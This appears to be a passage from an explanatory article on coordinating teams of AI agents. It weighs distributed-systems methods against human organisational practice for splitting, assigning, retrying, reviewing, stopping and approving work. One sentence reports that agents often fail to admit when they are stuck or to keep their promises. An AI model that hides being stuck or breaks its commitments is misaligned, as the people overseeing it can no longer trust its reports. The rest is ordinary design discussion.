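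Agents also answer quickly. Slow agents typically delayed a round by only seconds in experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, whereas users of the Electric Elves could take an hour to respond. An agent can therefore quickly consult a teammate before it interrupts the engineer. This helps more if the teammate has different information than if it is a copy reading the same files.

### Offices and networks as models

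Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that designers who copy human organisations mostly rely on intuition and trial and error. With the theory of distributed systems, including results such as Amdahl's law, designers can make predictions before they build anything. If a team of agents doesn't behave as predicted, designers can see where they need a new theory.

The case for organising AI agents like human teams is strongest when the work requires interpretation. A request such as "add support for this format" leaves many details unspecified, and a result can be wrong without causing an error message. Human organisations have long dealt with such problems by asking what a client wants, having someone else review the work, and limiting who can approve it. But they also rely on people to recognise expertise, admit when they are stuck and keep their promises, which agents often fail to do.

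Neither model fits every control decision:

| Control decision | Useful practice from computer systems | Useful practice from human organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Split the task | Separate parts that don't depend on each other | Clarify what the client wants before dividing the work |
| Assign the parts | Give each ready task to one free agent | Give a difficult part to whoever knows most about it |
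| Order the parts | Follow the task graph | Change the order when priorities change |
| Retry after a failure | Repeat a step after a lost connection | Find out why the work was wrong before trying again |
| Judge a part finished | Run tests and check the files | Have someone else review what tests can't measure |
| Stop the run | Enforce limits that need no cooperation from the agents | Have someone decide whether more work is worthwhile |
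| Approve an outside effect | Block the action until approval arrives | Decide who has the authority to approve it |

Computer systems are a better guide than human organisations to ordering and assigning tasks with known dependencies, and to enforcing a stop. Human organisations are a better guide to clarifying an unclear task, judging work that has no reliable test, and deciding who can approve a release.

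Whether retrying helps depends on the kind of failure. If a writer agent loses its connection, software can repeat the step without understanding it. If the agent has misread a date field, a fresh copy with the same specification may well misread it too. Someone then has to change the information the agent has or give the decision to someone else.
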